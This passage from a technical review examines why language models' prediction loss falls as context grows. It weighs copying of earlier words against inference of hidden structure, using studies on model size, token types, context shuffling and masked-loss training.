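Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, look for a quantity inside the model that tracks the loss curve. They use "intrinsic entropy" for the amount of information in the model's internal state, which can increase as the model reads more context. They assume that a fixed fraction of any increase helps to predict the next token. If so, the ideal loss should fall linearly as intrinsic entropy rises.

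To test this, they gave models at least 10,000 passages at each context length and estimated how varied the final-layer states were. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and RecurrentGemma-9B, the correlation between this estimate and the loss was between −0.989 and −0.997, after they left out three very short contexts for RecurrentGemma. The result supports the assumed straight line, but it is weak evidence about why the loss falls. Both quantities change steadily with context length, so a strong correlation is not surprising, and the states would become more varied whether they stored a list of earlier words or an inferred topic. The slope also differed almost sevenfold between models, so the estimate depends partly on the model as well as the text.

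Another experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that the model can also change the shape of the curve. They trained small models with different context lengths on between 200 and 750 million tokens. Longer contexts lowered the loss on new text up to a point, then raised it. The best length increased with the amount of training data. Since the ideal loss cannot rise with more context, the rise must come from the models' failure to learn to use the extra context. A plateau, such as the one for poetry, might likewise occur because a model has failed to learn some of the structure in that kind of text.

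### The same curve from repeated words

Counting repeated words can also produce a power law, so repetition could still be the cause of a fall that continues for thousands of tokens. Under Heaps' law, which *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) discusses alongside Hilberg's, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1. Suppose a text of $n$ words contains $10\sqrt{n}$ different ones. The chance that the next word is new is then about $5/\sqrt{n}$, or 16% after 1,000 words and 8% after 4,000. If a cache's loss is always 3 nats higher on a new word than on a repeated one, the extra loss from new words falls from 0.47 nats per word to 0.24. It falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the form that Hilberg proposed for English.

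This is almost the same calculation as De Giuli's, with new words in place of new grammar rules. He attributes the fall to learning a hidden grammar, but someone who holds the surface-statistics view could explain the same curve equally well by a growing list of words that have already appeared in the text.

Changing the context can distinguish inferring hidden structure from counting earlier words, which the shape of the loss curve cannot do. Lufkin and colleagues cut the preceding text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the nearest chunk, so every word stayed in the context for a cache to count. The earlier text then provided less information about what followed, and the drop was larger with smaller chunks. A list of earlier words therefore cannot account for the whole gain from context, although part of the drop may have occurred because the models had not trained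 on shuffled text.

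## Whether larger models gain more from context

If larger models have lower perplexity because they infer more from the text, they should gain more than small ones from the same context. Researchers have looked for this extra gain since 2020 and have disagreed about whether it exists, partly because they measured it in different units.

### The same gain in different units

Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 nats at the 50th token to 3.6 at the 500th, and a large model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6. The table describes these two falls in five ways.

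| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Fall in perplexity | 18.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Fall in perplexity, as a percentage | 33% | 33% |
| Fall in loss, as a percentage | 10% | 13% |
| Share of the loss above 2.0 nats removed | 20% | 40% |

The small model gains more in perplexity points, but the large model gains more as a percentage of its loss. The last row assumes that an ideal predictor with unlimited context would have a loss of 2.0 nats. On that measure, the large model gains twice as much as the small model.

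Nats have a particular advantage for comparing models. Let $S$ be the small model, $B$ the big one, and $G$ the gain between the 50th token and the 500th. Rearranging the four losses gives

$$G_B-G_S=\big[L_S(500)-L_B(500)\big]-\big[L_S(50)-L_B(50)\big]$$

The big model therefore gains more only if its lead over the small model grows between the two positions. Both models read the same tokens, so subtracting their losses cancels the ideal loss at each position. This removes a problem with any single loss curve, which may fall simply because later text is easier to predict.

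The measure in the last row is also defensible, because once a model's loss is lower and the easy improvements are gone, reducing it by another 0.4 nats may be harder. Olsson and colleagues make this point about their own results. However, the percentages depend heavily on the lowest possible loss on real text, which nobody knows.

### Early measurements

Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss by position for transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For a model of fixed size, loss fell roughly as a power of the token's position in the 1,024-token context. They thought this pattern might come from correlations in language or from the way transformers are built and trained. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where a model has almost no context and can do little more than predict the overall frequencies of tokens, which a small model can also learn.

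Larger models also improved faster over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that these models can detect patterns with less context. This finding concerns where in the text the improvement happens, so it does not imply that the total improvement is greater.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) went further in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, claiming that larger models make "increasingly efficient use of in-context information". They tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on tasks with zero, one or several (typically 10 to 100) worked examples in the context. When the task was to remove random symbols from a word, extra examples improved accuracy much more in the larger models. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy with several examples also rose faster with model size than accuracy with none, although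 Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

Context can raise accuracy more in larger models even if it lowers every model's loss by the same amount. Suppose the correct answer has five tokens and a model samples each one from its predicted probabilities. Examples in the context lower a small model's loss from 1.0 to 0.6 nats per token, so its chance of producing the whole answer rises from 0.7% to 5%. In a large model, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance rises from 8% to 61%. The loss falls by 0.4 nats per token in both models, which makes each 7.4 times as likely to give the right answer, but accuracy rises by 53 percentage points in the large model and 4 in the small one.

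Brown and colleagues' results therefore do not conflict with Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes gain nearly the same amount, about 0.4 nats, between the 50th and 500th tokens.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that their choice of positions had produced this result, so they also compared the last token in the context, the 8,192nd, with tokens at many earlier positions. The gain still varied only slightly between models, and for some starting points it was slightly larger in the small ones. Around the 100th token, small models improved a little faster per token than large ones. The researchers suggested that the small models were making easy gains that the larger models had already made.

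The larger models still had a lower loss at every position. More than half of their lead appeared within the first ten tokens, and after that all the models improved by about the same amount. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' observation that larger models improve faster at the start. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the later gains are similar partly because larger models know more about the world and so need less information from the context, but they still found the similarity strange.

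### Contexts of thousands of tokens

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, came to the opposite conclusion about size. They trained four Llama 2 models further, on 400 billion tokens of longer sequences, and fitted each model's loss at context length $c$ with the curve

$$L(c)=\left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\beta}+\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the loss the model would approach with unlimited context, and $\beta$ controls how quickly it approaches that limit. The fitted $\beta$ rose with model size, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that larger models use context more effectively. We can also use the fitted curves to calculate the gains in the other units.

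| Parameters | $\beta$ | Gain from 50 to 500 tokens (nats) | Gain from 500 to 16,384 tokens (nats) | Fall in loss from 50 to 500 | Share of loss above $\gamma$ removed from 50 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 21% | 65% |
| 13 billion | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 20% | 67% |
| 34 billion | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 20% | 68% |
| 70 billion | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 21% | 69% |

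The smallest model gains most in nats over both ranges, but the gains are almost identical as a percentage of the loss. Only the last column supports the claim that larger models use context more effectively, because $\beta$ describes how fast a model approaches its own limit, not how far its loss falls. The limits range from 1.56 nats for the smallest model to 1.35 for the largest. If both are measured against 1.35, the shares are 50% for the smallest model and 69% for the largest, so the larger model's advantage on this measure does not depend on using separate limits.

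These figures come from smooth curves whose three fitted constants can partly offset one another, so a difference of a few hundredths of a nat means little. A safer conclusion is that the gain in nats does not grow with size over this range. This is consistent with the similarly shaped curves that Lufkin and colleagues found across model sizes, and with the nearly equal results of three of Scheibner and colleagues' models at long range.

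Model design can limit the use of distant text regardless of size. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2 could not effectively use text more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after much training on long sequences, because its method of encoding token positions weakened attention to distant tokens. After they changed one constant in this encoding, the 7-billion-parameter model could repeat the first sentence of a text from up to 32,768 tokens back. The change lowered perplexity on books only from 6.55 to 6.32, or 0.035 nats, and on Wikipedia by less than 0.01 nats. A model can therefore gain a new ability to use distant text while its average loss hardly changes.

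The sequence length used in training also affects the comparison. Xiong and colleagues trained their two smaller models on sequences of 32,768 tokens but the two larger ones on only 16,384, so comparing all four at the longer length would be unfair to the larger models. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) tested versions of Llama 2 with extended context limits on a set of 13 artificial long-context tasks, including finding facts hidden in long texts. The models tended to do worse when the text was as long as their new limit. Weak results at the longest context lengths may therefore reflect how a model was trained rather than how much it could infer.

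Two papers from 2026 focus on the few tokens that Llama-3.1-8B needs distant text to predict. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* fits separate curves to the loss on these tokens and to ordinary loss on short web texts, each as a function of model size and training data. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* fits the loss on such tokens with one term for model size, one for training on short texts and one for training on long texts, plus a constant. Because the terms are added, extra training on long texts lowers the loss by the same amount in a large model as in a small one under this formula. The paper also tests formulas in which the terms interact.

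Neither curve measures the gain from context. A large model might predict these tokens better even if it could see only the last few thousand tokens. To find out whether size increases the benefit of distant text, researchers would have to score the same tokens with short and long contexts in models of several sizes.

### More training data and longer usable context

Scale also means more training data, which is a more specific reason to expect larger gains from context. To use a token 100 places back, a model must learn how tokens that far apart are related. These relations are weak, so a small training set may not contain enough evidence to learn them.

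Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) worked this out for artificial text in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. Their source replaces a hidden symbol with two others, then replaces each of those with two more, and so on until it has produced a string of visible tokens. One version has three levels of replacement, so each string has eight tokens. Every hidden symbol in that version has eight possible replacements. The model must predict the last token from the other seven.

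Two tokens are strongly correlated if they share a recent ancestor in this tree, and the correlation weakens the further up their common ancestor is. A finite training set gives only noisy estimates of these correlations, so a model can detect only those stronger than the noise. For this source, detecting each further level of the tree takes 64 times as much data and extends the usable context, from one token to three and then to seven.

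Transformers trained on this text improved in steps, at close to the amounts of data the theory predicted. When Cagnetta and Wyart gave them a shorter context, their loss stopped falling at the corresponding step, so the later improvement must have come from using more of the context. On real text from Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia, the loss levelled off at an amount of training data that depended on context length, and they could estimate this amount from the correlations between tokens.

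Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a prediction of how fast loss falls with more data. Their theory needs two measurements. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, which they describe as $n^{-\beta}$. The other is how quickly the ideal loss approaches its limit as the context grows, which they describe as $n^{-\gamma}$. (These exponents are unrelated to the constants in Xiong and colleagues' curve.)

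With $P$ training tokens, the noise in an estimated correlation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{P}$. The usable context $n^*$ ends where the correlation falls to the level of the noise:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta}\propto P^{-1/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If a model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within this range, its loss depends mainly on how far the range extends. Substituting $n^*$ into the formula for the ideal loss gives

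$$L(P)-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $H_\infty$ is the entropy rate. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of ideal loss, $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Decay of correlations, $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
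| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in usable context with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Resulting fall in loss above the entropy rate | 35% | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each collection. The measured exponents were consistent with the predictions over most of the range, including all 8 data points for WikiText and up to 10 of the first 12 for TinyStories. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths differ only in scale. When they rescaled the data axis by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss axis by $n^{-\gamma}$, the curves roughly coincided.

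Cagnetta and colleagues obtained $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens in the text, but they had to estimate $\gamma$ from the loss curves of models trained on the most data. The theory therefore uses how loss falls with context in a well-trained model to predict how loss falls with training data. This is still a prediction, because the fitting does not force the two rates to be related in this way.

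Usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, correlations decayed at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the rate at shorter distances. They leave open whether the theory applies to models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

Olsson and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a simple extension of the theory to longer contexts. Their models never saw the same text twice, so more training also meant more data. According to the theory, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens should grow gradually as the usable context expands from 50 to 500 tokens. Before induction heads formed, however, the models' predictions stopped improving at around the 50th token in the context. Once the heads formed, the models rapidly became able to use text much further back. After that the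 gain stayed constant, although the full-scale models went on to train on more than 100 billion tokens. Perhaps the models had already seen enough data to support a usable context of more than 500 tokens by the time they developed a mechanism that could use it. Alternatively, correlations between pairs of tokens may not determine how much distant text a model can use once it can copy.

The theory does not settle whether models use longer contexts by inference or by counting. In the artificial grammar, correlations between distant tokens let a model work out the hidden symbols. But a correlation between two tokens is also a surface statistic, and Cagnetta and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues' infini-gram counts gave a similar curve of loss against context. They expect counting methods to need far more data as the context grows, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially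 with length. How quickly transformers improve with data is therefore better evidence against simple counting than the shape of their loss curves.

### What a constant gain could mean

If the gain from the 50th token to the 500th is the same at every model size, larger models might simply be better at general prediction. They have learned more words, facts and common phrases, which helps equally throughout a document. The same result would also fit the inference view if larger models make the same inferences as smaller ones but finish many of them before the 50th token.

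As an invented example of finishing early, suppose a document is equally likely to be a recipe or a court judgment, and each token gives a small model 0.05 nats of evidence about which it is. The small model needs 92 tokens to assign 99% probability to the correct type. A large model with more accurate predictions for both types of text might get 0.2 nats from each token and need only 23. After the 50th token, the large model would have almost nothing to gain from more evidence about the type, while the small model would still be improving.

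Finishing early would therefore make the large model's later gain smaller than the small model's. For the two gains to match, the large model would also have to infer something later in the text that the small model misses, such as a character's motives or the structure of an argument. These later gains would have to offset its earlier ones almost exactly. That could happen, but the inference view gives no reason to expect it across a thousandfold range of model sizes.

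The general-prediction account has a milder version of the same problem. A model that already predicts a name well gains less when the name is repeated, just as Grave and colleagues' cache helped a better-trained network less, so larger models should gain slightly less from repetition. The small differences that Olsson and colleagues found at some positions, and the larger ones in Xiong and colleagues' curves, are in this direction. But they would also fit the idea that small models are later making inferences that large models have already made.

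Memorisation would be more likely to produce a gain that grows with model size, since the GPT-Neo models recalled more when they were larger and when they had more context. Olsson and colleagues' score stayed constant across model sizes, which is evidence that such recall does not make up much of the average gain, at least on their test text.

Larger models' lead appears early, which favours the explanation that they are better at prediction in general. Ten tokens often reveal little about a document, but they are enough for a model to use its knowledge of common phrases. The two explanations overlap, however, because better general knowledge also helps a model infer hidden structure sooner. For example, a model can recognise a court judgment from the word "appellant" only if it has learned where that word tends to occur.

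Context-length probing could help separate these explanations. Researchers could choose tokens from late in each document and score them with a small and a large model, using only the previous 10, 50 or 500 tokens as context. If the larger model's lead comes from knowledge of short phrases, it should be close to its full size at 10 tokens and change little with more context. If larger models identify the kind of document sooner, the lead should grow between 10 and 50 tokens, then shrink as the small model catches up.

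## Which words become easier to predict, and what in the context helps

A fall of 0.4 nats in loss between the 50th token and the 500th averages over all kinds of words. If most of it comes from names and phrases already used in the document, copying probably explains it. If words that are new to the document also become easier to predict, the model must be getting something else from the context. To find the source of the gain, researchers have split it by type of token, damaged the context and measured how much of the gain remains, and trained a model so that copying does little to reduce its training loss.

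### Names and repeated words

In their context-length probing experiments, Cífka and Liutkus found that most of the average improvement came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. In their largest model, GPT-J, the loss on most parts of speech levelled off after only 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict with short contexts, but they became steadily easier to predict as the context grew. They became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens, and the predictions continued to improve after that.

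Copying would produce this pattern, because a name is hard to guess until the text has introduced it. Inference could also produce it, since a text about the French Revolution makes "Robespierre" more likely even before his name appears.

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) separated words that had already appeared from words that had not. They tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that could read 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. They scored about 220,000 tokens and varied how much preceding text the model received. Average perplexity stopped improving once the context reached about 2,000 tokens, but some groups of tokens kept getting easier to predict as the context grew longer.

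About 22,000 of the tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and these kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. When Sun and colleagues deleted the distant occurrences, the same tokens became harder to predict. Deleting distant occurrences made no difference to tokens that had also appeared within the last 2,000. The model evidently retrieved repeated words from far back only when there was no closer copy.

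Another 36,000 tokens did not occur in the preceding text, but they also became easier to predict as the context grew, up to about 5,000 tokens. Neither a cache of earlier words nor literal copying can explain this improvement. Some of it may come from related forms earlier in the text, since "swoop" and "swooped" can be different tokens, and some from information about the book's subject.

Sun and colleagues also found a case where copying would have given the wrong answer. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10 nats, even though the model could now have copied the earlier "V". The model had learned the simple rule that chapter numbers go up by one, and applying it requires more than repeating an earlier token.

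Sun and colleagues concluded that these models rarely used distant text and, when they did, mostly used it in superficial ways. The perplexity of rare tokens, for example, fell only from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, an improvement of less than 0.02 nats, and rose again when the context grew further.

### What newer models show

The plateau at 2,000 tokens was a limitation of those models. Hu and colleagues found that three newer models, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, kept improving up to 64,000 tokens of context on books from the same collection. The newer models may have seen some of these books in training, so recall could account for part of the difference.

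Each time the context doubled, predictions generally improved most for nouns and adjectives and least for function words and punctuation. They also tended to improve more for the first token of a word than for its later tokens, which is unsurprising because the beginning of a word already helps to predict its ending.

Hu and colleagues also looked at repeated phrases. For each token, they counted how often the five-token sequence ending in it occurred in the newly added text, compared with the text the model already had. Tokens whose sequence was relatively more common in the new text tended to gain more, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This supports the copying explanation but does not show what share of the gain came from copying.

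Hu and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that models become overconfident as the context grows. The models' probability distributions became sharper even on tokens where their top choice was wrong. However, an ideal predictor can show the same pattern. In the example of the bag with two coins, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 before the first flip and nearly 0.9 once it has identified the coin that favours heads. It is then more confident even on the 10% of flips that come up tails, although its probabilities are correct. Also, sharper distributions lower the average loss only if the added confidence is justified often enough, so overconfidence alone can't explain falling perplexity.

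Most tokens still need little context in newer models. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on text that included government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They selected tokens that a model predicted correctly and by a clear margin over its second choice, then looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text that still gave a correct and confident prediction. The last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of these tokens, even when the full context was 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long.

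These 75–80% of tokens may still become easier to predict with earlier text. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 with 32 tokens of context and 0.95 with 6,000. By Vakilian and colleagues' measure, 32 tokens are enough as long as the second most likely token has a much lower probability, but the longer context lowers the loss by 0.64 nats. When they instead required the whole probability distribution to be close to the one from the full context, more tokens needed a long context. They also excluded every token that the model failed to predict, which probably left out many words appearing for the first time.

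The results are consistent with each other if more context slightly changes how predictable most tokens are and greatly changes how predictable a few are. Improvements on some tokens would then largely cancel out declines on others in the average, as they did when Hu and colleagues doubled the context.

*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) tests a new training method on the few tokens that need distant text, and separates better use of that text from better prediction in general. The method lowered the loss on these tokens by 0.0239 nats with 32,000 tokens of context, 3.5 times its effect on all tokens. It also lowered their loss by 0.0092 nats when the model received only a short context. The benefit of distant text therefore grew by 0.0147 nats, about 61% of the improvement, and the rest came from better prediction using nearby words.

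### Measuring what survives when the context is damaged

Breaking the gain down by token shows where it occurs but not what in the context produced it. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, addressed this by shuffling or deleting parts of the context. They measured the effect in terms of usable information, a concept that Yilun Xu and colleagues had introduced the year before. If $Y$ is the next token and $X$ is some extra context, the usable information in $X$ is

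$$I(X\to Y)=\min_{p_1}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_1(Y)\right]-\min_{p_2}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_2(Y\mid X)\right]$$

Both minima are over models of a chosen class, such as transformers of a certain design. The formula compares the lowest loss any model in that class can reach with and without the extra context.

Limiting the class of models matters when information is present but too hard to extract. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text that contains a hashed password (one scrambled by a function that is very hard to reverse), followed by the password itself. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every possible password until one produced the hash. No practical model can do this, so for such models the hash contains almost no usable information about the password.

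To measure the effect of damage, they calculated how much of the benefit of the extra context disappeared:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{L_{\text{damaged}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

For example, if the loss were 3.04 nats without the extra text, 3.00 with it and 3.01 with a damaged version, the damage would have removed a quarter of the usable information.

O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model from scratch for each kind of damage, using the GPT-2 design and about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They did this because a model trained only on ordinary text may have a higher loss on scrambled passages simply because they are unfamiliar, even if the scrambling removed nothing useful. A model trained on scrambled passages can learn to use whatever information they still contain.

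Whether the models were retrained on damaged context made a large difference. When O'Connor and Andreas damaged the context only at test time, deleting words greatly increased the loss, even for deletions that barely increased the retrained models' loss. The shuffling experiment by Lufkin and colleagues has the same problem.

Retraining also has a drawback, because it shows how well a model can predict from damaged text after training on such text, but not how an ordinary model uses intact text. A model trained on lists of nouns might learn to reconstruct relations between the nouns that an ordinary model would read directly from the sentences.

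### Which kinds of damage matter

In the main experiments, the damaged stretch was 512 tokens long, and undamaged text separated it from the token to be predicted. This undamaged text was up to 256 tokens long in the mid-range test and between 256 and 512 in the long-range test. Repeating the experiments with a damaged stretch of 1,024 tokens led to largely the same conclusions. The table shows the share of the usable information that remained after the damage.

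| What the model received in place of the distant text | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentences in random order | 83% | 86% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 86% | 59% |
| Groups of three words shuffled within each sentence | 84% | 65% |
| Groups of three words shuffled across the whole stretch | 69% | 50% |
| All words shuffled across the whole stretch | 59% | 16% |
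| Only the nouns, in their original order | 80% | Over 100% |
| Only names, dates and quantities | 61% | 69% |
| The 512 tokens that came just before the stretch | 45% | 31% |

The long-range percentages are shares of a small gain, because extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats.

The paper's abstract reports smaller losses than its detailed results do. According to the abstract, shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything but nouns each removed less than 15% of the information at both ranges. In the detailed results, shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% at long range, and keeping only nouns removed 20% at mid-range.

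Deleting words cannot add information, so a share above 100% needs another explanation. O'Connor and Andreas attribute it to overfitting. The model with the full text learned accidental patterns from its fairly small training set, and deleting most of the words left fewer such patterns to learn. Overfitting may also have made other kinds of damage look less harmful.

When distant text was reduced to its nouns, the models predicted at least as well as they did with the full text. A list of nouns leaves out most of the grammar and most of what the text asserts. For example, "dog, man" does not specify who bit whom. This result is the best evidence that detailed syntax and propositions from several hundred tokens back did not measurably lower these models' perplexity. The models were small and trained on little text by current standards, so larger ones might use more of this information.

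Shuffling words within groups of three removed 41% of the long-range information, even though it seems much milder than deleting everything but the nouns. A likely reason is that shuffling breaks up names and other fixed phrases, while a list of nouns keeps pairs like "Pierre Vinken" together. A model that has read that name can raise the probability of "Vinken" the next time it reads "Pierre", which is harder if the two words have been swapped or separated.

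The nouns result is compatible with inference as well as copying, because a list of nouns is enough to identify a document's topic and often its genre. But the other results count against the simplest version of each. Shuffling all the words in the context does not change how often each one occurs, so a cache could still count them and a topic could still be recognisable from them, yet only 16% of the long-range information survived.

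O'Connor and Andreas tested the topic explanation more directly by replacing the distant text with the passage just before it in the same document, which is usually on the same topic. This preserved only 45% of the information at mid-range and 31% at long range, so they concluded that the general topic does not explain why long contexts help. But the in-context inference view does not depend on the topic alone. Knowing the genre helps prediction so little after the first 50 tokens that any large later gain from inference has to come from particulars, such as which events or people the current section is about, and the replacement passage would often lack those.

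Names, dates and quantities alone preserved 61% at mid-range and 69% at long range. The remaining 39% and 31% must depend on other words or how the words are arranged.

Sun and colleagues shuffled up to 6,000 distant tokens, or replaced them with text from another book, without retraining their model. Average perplexity hardly changed as long as the nearest 2,000 tokens were intact. The lack of retraining is less of a problem here, because text unfamiliar to the model should have raised perplexity.

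Shuffling or replacing the distant text did hurt the prediction of tokens whose only earlier copies were in that text. Their perplexity was 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement. Shuffling was almost as harmful as replacement, even though it kept the copies in the context and only separated them from their neighbouring words. The model apparently needed those words to find the right copy, as an induction head does.

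### Training a model not to copy

Damaging the context can't show what a model would have learned if training had not rewarded copying. To test this, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. One was an ordinary language model. The other's training loss excluded any token that had already appeared after the same preceding token in that context, though these tokens stayed in the model's input.

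Suppose "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice in a text. The second "Dursley" does not count towards the loss, because an induction head could have copied it. The second "Mrs" does count, unless the same word came before it both times. This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

The change greatly reduced copying. At the end of training, the masked-loss model's accuracy on repeated sequences of random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever attended strongly to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

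Şahin and colleagues also checked whether training on fewer tokens could explain this. They trained another model for 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens, chosen at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the masked-loss model reached only 13.3% at that stage.

The ordinary model's token-loss difference rose suddenly during training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the masked-loss model, it got worse as training went on. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could correctly predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, both models improved with context, and neither showed a sudden jump. The masked-loss model scored slightly higher, but the gap was not statistically significant.

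The sudden jump therefore comes from copying, but some of the gain from context develops gradually without it. A model that has largely failed to learn to copy still predicts new material better at the 500th token than at the 50th.

However, the experiment does not cleanly remove copying. When "Mrs" appears again after an earlier "Mrs Dursley", the masked loss ignores the next word if it is "Dursley" but counts it if it is "Potter". In every case that counts, the word that came next the first time is wrong, so training discourages the model from repeating it. Şahin and colleagues found signs of this. Among the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token to be copied, six lowered its probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

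After 5,000 steps, the loss on new text was 3.76 nats for the masked-loss model, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random exclusions. The 1.09-nat gap between the first two overstates what copying contributes, because part of it probably comes from the masked-loss model learning to avoid correct repetitions, as well as failing to learn to make them. Avoiding repetition helps on texts where copying fails, which may explain the masked-loss model's slightly higher score on those texts.

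Selecting tokens that cannot be copied also makes the gain from context look smaller than it is. A pair ending at the 50th token must not have appeared in the few dozen tokens before it, while a pair ending at the 500th must not have appeared in almost 500. Common pairs such as "of the" are therefore less likely to be selected later in the text, so the tokens selected at the 500th position are probably harder to predict than those selected at the 50th.

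### Tasks whose answers are not in the context

Şahin and colleagues also tested 34 tasks in which the model sees five worked examples and must produce an answer of the same kind. For instance, given "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", it should complete "Egypt" with "Cairo". Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may happen to appear among the examples. The researchers therefore tested each task again using examples that did not contain the correct answer.

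| | Ordinary model | Masked-loss model | Tasks with a significant difference | Of these, masked-loss model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 22 | 13 |
| Answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 28 | 26 |

The results do not support the idea that a model must learn to copy well before it can learn tasks like these. Both models also learned the tasks at about the same point in training. The ordinary model's lower accuracy when the answer was missing from the examples suggests that some of its success on the standard version came from copying.

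In the second version, the examples never contain the correct answer, so repeating an answer from them is always a mistake. The masked-loss model had learned to avoid repetition, so its advantage on this version should not be taken as evidence that it had learned the tasks better. Accuracy was also low on many tasks. On single-word translation, the ordinary model averaged 4.3% and the masked-loss model 6.1%.

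The main comparison used one training run for each model. Two more sets of runs with different random starting points gave similar results, as did a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models are small compared with current ones.

### How much of the gain is copying

The 31.7% of tokens that were excluded is best seen as an upper limit on the share of tokens that exact copying of pairs can help to predict. It doesn't measure how much of the gain from context comes from copying, because many of these tokens were easy to predict anyway. For example, a model doesn't need an earlier "of the" to predict "the" after "of".

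Copying's share of the fall in loss can also be larger than this figure. As an invented example, suppose that copying helps with 10% of tokens at the 50th position and 30% at the 500th, and saves 2 nats each time. Copying alone would then lower the loss by 0.4 nats between the two positions, as much as Olsson and colleagues measured, even though it helped with at most 30% of tokens.

The share of the improvement due to copying may have no single correct value, because copying and inference can help predict the same tokens. Suppose a model's average loss late in a text is 3.0 nats if it can do neither, 2.7 if it can only copy, 2.8 if it can only infer and 2.65 if it can do both. Adding copying first lowers the loss by 0.30 nats, or 86% of the total gain of 0.35. But removing copying from a model that can also infer raises the loss by only 0.15 nats, or 43% of the gain. A model trained without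 copying may also learn to make more use of other information.

The evidence supports a rough division between copying and other sources of improvement. Copying accounts for most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference, and probably for most of the finished model's gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. It also accounts for much of the benefit of text thousands of tokens back, which helps most with names and repeated phrases. But words that copying cannot predict also become easier to predict as the context grows.

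Some of that remainder may still be repetition. The masked-loss experiment excluded repeated pairs, but not single words that recur after a different word, and a cache can predict those words. Some of the remainder may also be near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which are different tokens. Şahin and colleagues tested for near-copies with a stricter model that excluded pairs of similar tokens as well as identical ones, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss. During training, this model's token-loss difference still rose on texts where neither exact copies nor near-copies helped.

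Other sources of improvement include associations between words, such as "owl" making "birds" more likely, and inference about the document's topic, style or format. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text. A model that raises the probability of many cooking terms after reading "flour" and "oven" might be adding up separate associations, or it might have identified the text as a recipe. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so researchers cannot check whether the model's predictions change by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

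## Tests on artificial sources whose hidden structure is known

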